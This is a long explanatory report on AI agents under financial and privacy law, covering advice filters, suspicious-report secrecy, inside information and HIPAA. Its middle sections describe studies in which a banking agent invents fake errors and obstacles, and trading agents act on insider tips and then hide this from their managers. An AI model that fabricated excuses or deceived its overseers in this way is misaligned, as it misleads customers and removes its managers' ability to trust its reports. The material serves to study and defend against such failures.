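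The wording of the law partly supports his objection. Section 19 applies to any person, and article 53 depends on the advice given, not the tool's intended purpose. An unauthorised company is also subject to the wider of the two tests, so its chatbot could give regulated advice without considering anyone's circumstances. The remaining questions would be whether the company acted by way of business, whether it did so in the UK, and whether a company "advises" when its model produces a sentence that none of its staff has read. Charging a monthly subscription would make it hard to deny that the company acted by way of business.

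The FCA's distinction has a precedent in Article 54, which exempts newspapers and regularly updated information services if their principal purpose is something other than investment advice. A general assistant's principal purpose is also something else, though it isn't obvious that a chatbot counts as either kind of publication. There is also a practical argument for the distinction. If developers of general assistants needed authorisation for every remark about a fund, the cheapest way to comply would be to block most conversations about money, including those with people who can't afford an adviser.

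Mills expects the boundary to come under pressure when AI moves from supplying information to recommending options. He reports complaints from regulated firms that they can't offer the personalised help that unregulated chatbots give freely. In July 2026 he recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models within three to six months. The review would cover how consumers use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the advice boundary and the "by way of business" test apply to a conversation. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave things as they are. For the longer term, he suggested that the FCA seek more direct powers over services outside its remit.

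Peers have also challenged the FCA over whether to bring such platforms within its remit, as Hughes (2026) reported in September in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*. The FCA has so far preferred to clarify the boundary rather than move it. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech on 19 October, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Rusu (2026), asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their models' answers. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), she said the FCA was working six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing plans, but set no deadline for the disclaimers.

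Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out lobbying for new legislation on AI, as Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Alongside it, the regulator told firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when an agent does the work, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

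The request for disclaimers is based on two surveys. In July the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the sample wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. International Adviser adds that 32% expected compensation from the official schemes if the advice went wrong. The earlier survey, in April, asked 5,026 users of financial services about a case in which a general-purpose tool gives advice on investment options. Only 40% correctly said that there was no formal route to redress.

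A disclaimer could correct these beliefs, but it may not change what people do. In the July survey, 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate, yet 38% would happily make an investment decision based solely on its output. At least 11% therefore gave both answers.

### How an external filter reads an answer

The bank has no such choice about its own chatbot, so it needs a filter. The three common kinds of filter differ mainly in how they represent the rule.

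| | Keyword rules | Trained classifier | Model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | The characters of one message | One message, sometimes with the question | The policy and as much of the conversation as fits |
| Where the rule is | In a list of patterns | In weights learned from labelled examples | In a document that people can read |
| How to change the rule | Edit the list | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the document |
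| Typical delay | Well under a millisecond | Milliseconds | A second or more |

A *keyword rule* might block any answer that has "buy", "switch" or "move" shortly before a fund's name. It would catch the recommendation to move £90,000 but miss the answer in doubt. It would also block "To cancel your order to buy the Cautious Fund, go to Settings".

A *trained classifier* learns from answers that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. It turns an answer into a list of numbers *h*, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is forbidden:

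*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts all of these until the probabilities fit the labels. If three of five lawyers would label the answer in doubt as advice, a well-trained classifier should give it a probability of about 0.6.

Someone then has to choose the threshold for blocking. If letting through a forbidden answer costs *C* and blocking a lawful one costs *D*, blocking is cheaper on average when *pC* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

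*p* > *D* / (*C* + *D*)

A bank that considers a missed piece of advice 20 times as bad as a needless block should block any output with a probability of being advice above 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and classifiers are often overconfident about text unlike their training data.

A *model with a written policy* receives the bank's rules in its prompt, along with the conversation and the draft answer. The policy might forbid any answer that favours one fund and refers to anything the customer has revealed about herself. The model then gives a verdict, often with reasons. A lawyer can read and correct the policy, but not a classifier's weights, and the bank can change a rule the same afternoon. However, the model still has to interpret the policy, and the judge models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about written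 rules. Baracaldo's warning against models that check themselves also applies, so the bank should not use the chatbot's own model as the filter.

Many products mix these approaches. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, is a language model trained as a classifier, with a list of hazard categories in its prompt. One category covers specialised financial, medical and legal advice. This category bears little relation to the UK boundary, since it would count a suitable recommendation from a fully authorised bank as a violation.

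### Where the filter runs and what follows a block

An *input filter* checks the customer's question before it reaches the chatbot. It can save the computation needed to generate an answer and catch attempts to manipulate the model, but it has to predict what the model will reply. "Should I move to the Cautious Fund?" can be answered lawfully, so a filter that blocked the question would over-block. The bank might do better to use the input filter for routing, for example by sending questions about a particular fund to a stricter prompt.

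An *output filter* checks the draft answer before the customer sees it. Chatbots usually display their text as they write it, so by the time the filter can check a whole sentence, that sentence is already on the customer's screen. The bank can hold back the full answer until it has been checked, which causes a delay, or check it in pieces and risk a customer reading half of a recommendation. If the agent can also send emails, they need to pass through the same filter. Otherwise the customer could get a blocked answer by asking the chatbot to email it to her.

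When the filter blocks an answer, the system can refuse, show lawyer-approved guidance, pass the customer to a human adviser, or ask the model to try again. Trying again often gives the most helpful result, but each attempt makes it more likely that prohibited advice will get through. Suppose a question is so leading that every draft contains advice, and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each draft, independently of the others. With three attempts, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Allowing only one retry before showing the approved guidance would keep the chance below 10%.

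### How well filters do in tests

In 2025 Bloomberg researchers published *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, which lists the risks that matter to financial firms, including partiality about investments, disclosure of confidential information and misconduct such as insider dealing. They tested openly available guardrail models on material from *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and found that the guardrails missed most of these risks.

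This is not very surprising, because developers trained most of those guardrails to recognise categories such as hate speech, violence and sexual content, which usually have distinctive vocabulary. "You should move into the Cautious Fund" is polite and may even be sensible, but the bank lacks the permission to write it, and the guardrail cannot detect that.

A filter's score depends heavily on the test. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 4% of safe answers and had an F1 score of 0.94. On the AI Act and GDPR cases in Hu and colleagues' experiment, it did no better than chance.

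Some filters take a written policy as input, so developers can at least give them the correct rule. OpenAI released an open-weight model of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. In OpenAI's main test, the model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5 with reasoning at 43.2%. This is a strict measure, so the rate for a single policy would be higher. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy alone.

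Anthropic combined the two ideas in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where a language model used a written list of permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples for classifiers. In automated tests, these cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. However, the forbidden content mostly concerned chemical weapons, which bank customers' innocent questions rarely resemble. Lawful guidance about a pension is harder to separate from prohibited content because it looks very much like pension advice.

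All of these filters are at least a year old, and current models would probably do better. A bank would still need to test them on its own borderline answers, labelled by its own lawyers.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the bank's chatbot drafts a million answers, of which 1% contain forbidden advice. The filter blocks 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It therefore blocks 9,500 forbidden answers and misses 500, but it also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 lawful answers. Only about a third of its 29,300 blocks are correct.

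In general, if *π* is the share of answers that are forbidden, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of lawful answers it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are right is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The filter's own error rates are only part of this formula. The table keeps them fixed and changes how common forbidden answers are.

| Forbidden share of a million answers | Caught | Missed | Lawful answers blocked | Blocks that are right |
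|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Test sets often contain about as many forbidden drafts as permitted ones, so a supplier could truthfully report that 98% of its filter's blocks were correct. At the bank, where only 1% of drafts are forbidden, the figure would be 32%. Improving the chatbot would make the filter look even worse. If better training cut forbidden drafts to 0.1%, more than 95% of blocks would be mistakes, even though customers would receive far less unlawful advice.

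A second check on the blocked answers can greatly reduce the number of lawful answers blocked. Suppose a slower model rereads all 29,300 and upholds the block on 95% of the forbidden answers and 10% of the lawful ones. The system then blocks 9,025 forbidden answers and 1,980 lawful ones, so 82% of its blocks are right. It also lets through another 475 forbidden answers, bringing the total missed to 975. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because when one filter misclassifies an answer, the other is likely to do the same. Human reviewers would presumably be more accurate, but at two minutes per answer they would need nearly 1,000 hours, and customers would have to wait.

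The forbidden answers that the filter misses are harder to find. The original filter passes 970,700 answers, of which 500, or about one in 1,900, are forbidden. A lawyer who reads a random sample of 1,000 passed answers has a 60% chance of finding no forbidden ones. The bank would learn more from a sample weighted towards answers that only just passed.

Over-blocking also carries legal risk for the bank. Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA's general standard for how firms treat retail customers, firms should communicate in a way that lets people make timely and properly informed decisions. A company can comply with the marketing rules by not sending an email, but a bank that refuses to explain the difference between its own funds may fall short of the Duty.

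### Advice that builds up over several turns

So far the filter has checked one answer at a time. Suppose the customer mentions her retirement plans and fear of losses, and the chatbot remarks that people nearing retirement often hold fewer shares. She asks which of the bank's funds hold fewer shares, and it names the Cautious Fund and the Bond Fund. When she asks about the Bond Fund, it explains that bonds alone may not keep up with inflation. She concludes that this leaves the Cautious Fund. The chatbot agrees and tells her where to find the button to switch funds.

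Each of these answers would probably pass the filter. One is a generality, another is a list, the one about bonds is a standard warning, and the last is mostly help with navigation. But by the end the chatbot has taken account of her circumstances, ruled out the alternatives and sent her to a single fund. The FCA's guidance on questionnaires that lead customers to a product calls for judging the process and its outcome as a whole. A court that took the same approach to the chat could easily find a personal recommendation, even though no single message contains one.

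The fault lies in the context that the test can read, *k* in the earlier notation. A filter that sees only the latest answer can't detect this pattern, however accurate it is. The simplest remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation at every turn. The total number of tokens it reads then grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. For 20 turns of 200 tokens each, it would read 42,000 tokens instead of 4,000. A bank can afford that, though a model may overlook more in a long transcript.

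Keeping a short record of the conversation takes less computation. A program could note whether the customer has revealed anything about her circumstances, how many funds are still under discussion, and whether the chatbot has commented on their merits. Once she has described herself and only one fund is left, the chatbot would switch to approved wording or offer her an appointment with an adviser. If the chatbot remembers customers between sessions, the record must be kept after the chat ends, since she might mention her retirement in March and ask about funds in May.

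Anthropic found a similar weakness in its filters for weapons information, which attackers could evade by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The improved version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation before it. That approach should also work for financial advice, where a bank's customers could cause the same problem quite often, usually without meaning to, by asking natural follow-up questions.

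Longer conversations also make false alarms more likely. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of lawful answers, independently each time, a conversation of ten lawful answers has an 18% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked.

### What a disclaimer changes

A bank is unlikely to avoid these limits by ending every answer with "This is not financial advice". The recommendation to move £90,000 would still name a particular fund and still rest on the customer's age, plans and fear of losses, and the legal test depends on those features. European securities regulators wrote in their 2010 guidance on the definition of advice that if a firm tells a client an investment would suit her needs, a disclaimer is unlikely to change the nature of the communication.

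Disclaimers can also cause a filter to pass unlawful answers. If most of the lawful answers in a classifier's training data ended with a disclaimer, the classifier may have learned to treat disclaimers as a sign that an answer is lawful. The bank can prevent this by removing standard disclaimers before the filter checks the draft and adding them back afterwards.

The disclaimers Rusu asked for have a different purpose, which is to tell people that a general-purpose chatbot comes without the usual protections. This is true, and 44% of the young investors didn't know it. For the bank, a disclaimer may help with a truly general answer, because it makes clear that nobody considered the reader's circumstances. It helps much less if the reader described those circumstances two messages earlier and the chatbot used them in its reply.

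## Bank secrecy about suspicious activity reports and inside information

A filter can catch investment advice because the unlawful content is in the answer itself, but an answer can also reveal a secret without mentioning it. Suppose a bank has reported a customer for suspected money laundering, and the law forbids it to tell him. He asks the bank's agent why his transfer is late. If the agent explains other customers' delays but declines to explain his, he may guess that he has been reported.

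### The American and British rules

American banks must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, evades the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The federal rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), makes the report confidential, along with "any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR". Anyone at the bank who is asked for such information must refuse, cite the rule, and notify FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

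British banks report their suspicions to the National Crime Agency. Section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, headed *Tipping off*, makes it a crime to reveal such a report or a money-laundering investigation, punishable by up to two years in prison. Most of the exceptions in the table come from section 333D, *Other permitted disclosures etc*.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
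| Secret | The report, and anything that would reveal it exists | That someone has made a report, even to the bank's own reporting officer, or that an investigation is under way or under consideration |
| Harm | None required | The disclosure must be likely to prejudice an investigation |
| Mental state | None in the wording | No offence if the person neither knows nor suspects that prejudice is likely |
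| Main exceptions | Disclosure to FinCEN, police and supervisors; some sharing within a banking group; the underlying facts and documents, if nobody involved learns of the report | Disclosure to supervisors or to help investigate crime; some sharing within a group or between institutions; a professional adviser dissuading a client from an offence |

In *R v Osmond* (2026), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a solicitor who had told his client that investigators were asking about a property purchase. Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA "tipping off" offence* reports that the prosecution did not have to prove actual harm to the investigation. It also made no difference that a wider investigation was already public, because the client did not know that this purchase was under scrutiny. The law firm adds that the offence requires no intent or recklessness. Section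 333D still protects a person who does not know or suspect that the disclosure is likely to do harm, so the firm slightly overstates the point when it says that "nothing more is required" beyond the offence's three elements. It is unclear whose knowledge counts when a chatbot writes a message that nobody at the bank has read.

### How a refusal gives the secret away

An American bank may not tell a customer whether it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), even when it has *not* filed one. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) explains why with an example. Someone suing a bank demands its internal documents on companies A, B and C, and the bank has filed a report only on A. If the bank hands over the documents on B and C but will neither confirm nor deny anything about A, it has probably revealed the report. A filter that blocks the terms "SAR" and "money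 laundering" would not have stopped any message in that exchange.

The size of the leak depends on how often the bank refuses other people. Suppose 100,000 customers ask the agent about a delay, and 1% of them have a report. The agent refuses to explain the delay to 90% of those with a report and to 5% of the others (perhaps because it can't find the cause). That makes 900 refusals to customers with a report and 4,950 to customers without one. By Bayes' rule,

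P(report | refusal) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A refusal raises the probability that a report exists from 1% to about 15%. An explanation is also informative because it lowers that probability to about 0.1%, so a money launderer who receives an explanation can carry on with more confidence.

Repeated questions make the leak worse. Each refusal multiplies the odds of a report by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If the customer asks about two separate payments and is refused both times, the probability of a report reaches 77%, assuming the refusals are independent given whether a report exists. In practice the same cause often explains both refusals, so he learns less from the second.

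Raising a 15% suspicion that a report exists may not legally count as disclosing it. FinCEN accepts that ordinary business records, such as a log with a clear pattern of cash deposits, can lead an informed reader to conclude that a report is likely, but it does not treat the records as confidential for that reason alone. A British court would ask whether the refusal was likely to prejudice an investigation. Nobody can give an engineer the exact percentage at which a hint becomes unlawful, so it is safer to aim for a reply that adds no information.

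### Making the reply independent of the secret

Let *S* be 1 if a report exists and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v* be everything the customer can already see, including his question and the missing payment. The stronger requirement is that, for every possible reply *r*,

P(*r* | *v*, *S* = 1) = P(*r* | *v*, *S* = 0)

The reply must be statistically independent of whether a report exists, given what the customer already knows. Then no reply changes the odds he assigns to a report existing, however many times he asks.

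The condition includes *v* because a delayed payment may itself hint at a report. A British bank that has asked the National Crime Agency for consent to a payment may have to hold it for seven working days, and longer if the agency refuses. The agent can't hide that the money hasn't arrived, so independence only ensures that its reply doesn't add to the hint.

The obvious method is to treat all customers alike, which means refusing many more of those who have no report. In the table, the refusal rate for reported customers stays at 90%.

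| Share of other customers refused | Customers without a report who get no explanation | Probability of a report after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 89,100 | 1.0% |

Only the last row achieves independence. To protect 1,000 reports, the bank must withhold an explanation from another 84,150 people, most of whose payments are probably late for ordinary reasons. This is large-scale over-blocking, and a bank might reasonably accept a little less secrecy. For example, if no reply multiplied the odds by more than 1.1, one reply could raise the probability from 1% to only about 1.1%.

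The bank can also explain delays whose cause is already public. If its status page announces an outage, the agent can mention the outage to every affected customer, whether or not the bank has filed a suspicious activity report on them.

Uniform wording isn't enough if the agent's other behaviour changes. A reply that takes ten seconds longer, or a transfer to a team that handles only suspicious accounts, can reveal as much as a refusal. The American rule lets a bank disclose the transactions behind a report, so the agent can keep showing a reported customer his balance and statements, and it should, because he would notice if it stopped.

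### Keeping the report out of the agent's context

Telling a model to keep the report secret is a weak way to make its output independent of the report. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. A reader model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reader was right for 79% of Llama 4's stories and 78% of Claude Opus 4.6's. It was right for only 42% of GPT-5.4's, which also suggests a leak, because reversing the reader's answers would beat guessing.

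A stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word made most models avoid the topic conspicuously. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, but not the story whose secret word was "lighthouse". Anyone who knew that the model usually chose this setting could have guessed the word from the absence of a lighthouse, much as the litigant could guess about company A.

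Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the secret was. The experiment used single words and mostly creative writing. A chat about a late payment leaves a model fewer choices, so it may well leak less. Still, the results support using a stock reply rather than one the model composes while trying to hide something.

It is more reliable never to give the agent the secret. A model's reply depends on its context and on the random numbers used to pick each token. If neither depends on *S* once *v* is fixed, the reply can't either. This holds no matter how persistent the customer is or how badly the model follows instructions.

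In practice, the bank would keep reports in a separate system for its financial crime staff. The agent's payment tool would return "not completed" for every late payment and have no field for the reason. Data that correlates with a report could still reveal that it exists. Examples are a special hold code, a colleague's note, or an "access denied" response that hides the report's contents but appears only for reported customers.

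Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested agents that handle shared trade data. When only the prompt stated the duty to protect certain fields, the contents of those fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When a check on the tool call enforced the duty, the contents never reached the model. But the check covered only the fields it named, and in all seven tests with sensitive values elsewhere, those values reached the model. A bank that removes the "report filed" field but leaves the free-text notes would have the same problem.

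A model that has the secret may also reveal it outside its answer. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave away passwords in its answers to unauthorised requests, but often did so in summaries of its reasoning. Some chat services display such summaries to users.

### Agents that invent excuses

An agent that can neither give a reason nor admit that it is withholding one may make something up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, June 2026), a study from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, grew out of a chance observation. During a test, a user told a GPT-4o banking agent that its connection would "die" unless it handed over billing information. The agent replied with fake error messages that included memory addresses, then returned to normal once the user offered to verify his identity.

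To reproduce this, the researchers gave GPT-4o the role of a bank agent that had to help with billing, while a separate controller blocked the step that would display the bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine levels of pressure, they removed honest options for the agent. At level 5, they removed the billing data and added a check for stepping out of character. At level 6, they told the agent it was unfamiliar with the bank's policies, and at level 7, they forbade it to take back earlier claims.

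At levels 0 to 3, the agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns, though it leaked data 62 times and dropped its persona 26 times. The researchers then ran eight 60-turn sessions, half at level 5 and half at level 7. The agent invented obstacles in six of these sessions. It did so in 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. It described "audit restrictions" and a slow hand-off to a billing module, although its prompt mentioned only a loading screen. In another test, the agent played a fraud analyst who had to update a customer without disclosing details of the investigation, which is close to the tipping-off problem. It claimed that the case system was undergoing a scheduled migration.

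The instructions partly prompted the fabrication that Rodríguez and colleagues call spontaneous. Level 2 permitted "plausible explanations", level 3 hinted at invented obstacles, and level 7 supplied examples. The levels were cumulative, so even the level 5 agent had apparently received the permission and the hints. At level 7, only a fabricated reply satisfied every rule, so the agent was arguably doing as instructed. The study also tested only GPT-4o, which is an old model. The results are better evidence about badly designed instructions than about how often current agents lie.

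The most useful result for a bank may be an exception in which an agent in the role of compliance officer did not fabricate at level 5. It used phrases such as "this matter is under review" and "I am not authorised to comment", which gave it an honest way to refuse.

Excuses are also a poor way to keep the secret. One of the simulated customers said that the bank's public status page showed no faults. If only reported customers hear about a migration, anyone who checks the page can tell that it is a cover story. Giving the agent correct information may not stop it from fabricating. At level 5, the agent used the real billing data when the researchers supplied it at turn 5, before the agent had made anything up, but ignored the data when they supplied it at turn 15, after three fabricated replies. They tried each timing only once.

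### A truthful neutral reply

For the late transfer, the agent could write: "Your payment of £8,000 hasn't gone through yet. I can't see the reasons for delays, and the bank doesn't give them in this chat. You can make a complaint here." This is true for every customer if the bank withholds the reasons from the agent and applies the policy to everyone. If the report were in the agent's context, "I can't see the reasons" would be a lie, so keeping the report out makes the reply honest as well as safe. The reply also mentions the bank's policy because the customer might otherwise conclude that nobody at the bank knows the reason.

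Several more natural replies fail:

- "There's no problem with your account" is false for a reported customer. For anyone else it comes close to saying that no report exists.
- "This is a routine check" may be false, and the agent has no way to know.
- "The law doesn't allow me to explain this delay" gives the report away if only reported customers see it, and is untrue if everyone does.

The statement "Some delays result from checks that the law doesn't let us discuss" is true no matter which customer receives it, and it is safe if every customer does. But it would probably alarm a customer who had only mistyped an account number.

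The customer may also ask directly whether the bank has reported him. The agent can say, "I can't answer that for any customer, whether or not a report exists." In the United States, the confidentiality rule requires a bank to cite it when refusing to answer. The agent should cite it in the same way to customers with and without a report, because citing it only when a report exists would reveal the report.

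An agent needs explicit permission to stop at the neutral reply. Instructions that also require it to resolve every query and never disappoint a customer recreate the conflict in the J.P. Morgan experiment. The bank can avoid this by stating that the neutral reply is a complete answer and by supplying approved wording, so that the model doesn't have to improvise.

### When another law requires an explanation

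A bank can't refuse to explain every account closure if it must explain most of them. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) normally require a British bank closing an account opened on or after 28 April 2026 to give 90 days' notice and a reason specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), this should make it easier for customers to challenge a closure or find another bank.

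The bank doesn't have to give this notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime, or if it can't complete its identity checks. Any conflicting legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, also takes priority. But once other customers receive detailed reasons, receiving none suggests that one of these exceptions applies. In a Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister estimated that about 64% of business account closures by eight banks in 2023 were due to suspicious activity, financial crime, due diligence or fraud. If banks explain nearly all other closures, a customer who gets no explanation can be fairly sure that his account is in this group. He still can't be sure that a report exists, because the group includes firms that failed to supply their documents.

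Baroness Neville-Rolfe objected in the debate that the exceptions could leave people unable to find out what they were accused of. Her concern is fairness, but the exceptions also create a secrecy problem that the agent can't solve. The bank can keep the agent from making it worse by having staff write the notices and instructing the agent to refer every customer to whatever the bank has sent.

### Inside information and the trading experiment

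*Inside information* is precise, non-public information that would probably move the price of a security if it became public, such as news of a coming merger. The UK's Market Abuse Regulation forbids people to trade on it, recommend that others do so, or disclose it outside the normal course of their work. American courts reach broadly similar results through the general ban on securities fraud.

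A word filter can't enforce the ban on trading, because the same order to buy shares may be lawful from an agent that knows nothing about the merger and unlawful from one that acts on the news. The agent's trades, like its replies about a late payment, need to be independent of the secret. Under the regulation, a company that holds inside information is not presumed to have used it if effective internal barriers kept it from the people who decided to trade. This provision refers to natural persons, so it doesn't clearly cover decisions made by a language agent, but withholding the information from the agent applies the same idea.

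*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) tested what an agent does when the barrier fails. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a company under pressure to perform, and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager without being instructed to deceive. This was an early demonstration that a model trained to be honest could mislead the people it worked for.

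In October 2026, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families (*When Agents Collude*, 2026). They varied the instructions from "ethical" to "ruthless" and applied five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to the company's survival or a high risk of detection. They also compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third made the decision.

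| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when questioned, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |

In one run, Llama-3.1-70B reasoned that it had to avoid admitting the tip, then told its manager that "my algorithms identified strong upward potential". These averages include runs with ruthless instructions, which no sensible bank would use, but ethical instructions did not reliably prevent the trades when the company's survival was at stake. The models are newer than the original GPT-4 but well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how the strongest models would behave.

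Training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, reduced the share of single-agent runs with a forbidden trade from 35% to 24%. Onyame and colleagues then trained each model further to match the token probabilities of a small model that had already learned honesty, using the same kind of sum as PolicyAlign. The share of all single-agent runs in which the deception continued under questioning fell from 31% to 16% after the first stage and 6% after the second. For teams of agents, the share fell from 62% to 30% and then 15%.

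Even the lower figures are too high for a bank that trades thousands of times a day, so it would also want a tool gate that checks each order against a list of companies the bank has inside information about. Here too, a refusal can disclose the secret, because if the gate rejects only orders for one company's shares, the agent and any customer it tells can infer that something is about to happen at that company. The gate could instead send those orders to compliance staff along with a random selection of ordinary ones, so that a delay alone would reveal much less.

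Honesty training may also conflict with bank secrecy. Some of the training examples taught the models to disclose harmful or deceptive instructions they had received. A model trained this way might be more willing to tell a customer about a suspicious activity report it was instructed to conceal, though Onyame and colleagues did not test this. The conflict doesn't arise if the report never enters the agent's context.

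## Privacy law and agents that handle personal data

Privacy law mostly regulates who may give information to whom and on what terms, and seldom forbids a particular string, so a constraint needs facts that the message doesn't contain. A clinic's agent may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, and the two emails could be identical except for the address. The clinic usually can't keep the diagnosis away from the agent, as a bank can with a suspicious activity report, because passing it on is part of the agent's job.

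### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of *contextual integrity* in 2004. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it as the view that privacy depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate to its context. Five facts describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, a duty of confidence or a court order. Changing any of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable.

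The US HIPAA Privacy Rule fits this scheme fairly well. It prohibits most healthcare providers and health insurers from disclosing a patient's health information unless the rule permits it. Suppose a clinic's agent drafts the sentence "Maria has asthma caused by flour dust" about a patient who works in a bakery. The subject and the type of information are the same in every row below.

| Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Under HIPAA |
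|---|---|---|---|
| Her clinic | The lung specialist treating her | For treatment | Allowed without her consent |
| Her clinic | Her employer | The manager wants to know why she is off work | Forbidden |
| Her clinic | Her employer | She has signed an authorisation | Allowed |
| A clinic the bakery hired to examine its staff | Her employer | The workplace exception | Allowed |
| Maria | Her employer | Her own choice | HIPAA does not apply |

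The workplace exception has four conditions. The clinic must have seen her at the employer's request, to monitor health at the workplace or to check for a work-related illness. It may disclose only its findings on those matters. The employer must need them to meet its duties under workplace safety law, and Maria must have had written notice. If *W* means that all four hold, the rule for doctors and employers is

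Forbidden(*m*) ⇔ *H* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*C* ∧ ¬*W*

where *H* means that a sender bound by HIPAA is disclosing a patient's health information, *A* that she has signed an authorisation covering the disclosure, and *C* that the recipient is a healthcare provider who will use it for treatment. (The full rule has many more exceptions, for example for payment and court orders.)

The email's wording shows the type of information and usually the subject. The clinic can establish *A* from its records, and the recipient from the address if it keeps a reliable directory. Purpose is harder to establish. A manager who writes "I need this for our safety records" may be telling the truth, but if the agent accepts such statements without checking, anyone could claim the exception.

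HIPAA also covers less than the theory does. If Maria tells her manager about her asthma and his agent emails the news to the whole bakery, most people would call that a breach of privacy, but HIPAA doesn't apply to him as her employer. The GDPR would apply to a European manager's company. It restricts the use of health data by almost any organisation, forbids using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and limits the data to what the purpose requires.

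### The blocked names in ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed to produce the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reported that it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT also erased the part of the answer it had already displayed. This suggests that an external filter searched the output for a string as the text appeared, though OpenAI did not describe the mechanism.

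OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold certain information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it confirmed a fix for that name. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the tool had a list of names. Users guessed that the people on it had asked for erasure under European law, which is plausible for some names but unproven.

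A ban of this kind depends on only one of the five parts of a flow, the subject, and identifies him only by name. Another report in the AI Incident Database pointed out that several people are called David Mayer. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who entered David Mayer as their own name in ChatGPT, which then refused to acknowledge it. While the ban lasted, someone called David Mayer couldn't have got help with his CV, and a teacher couldn't have pasted in a class list that included the name. Anyone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page could have put the name on it. The ban also did little to protect the person it was presumably meant for, since a model can describe someone without naming him.

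### Complaints about false personal data

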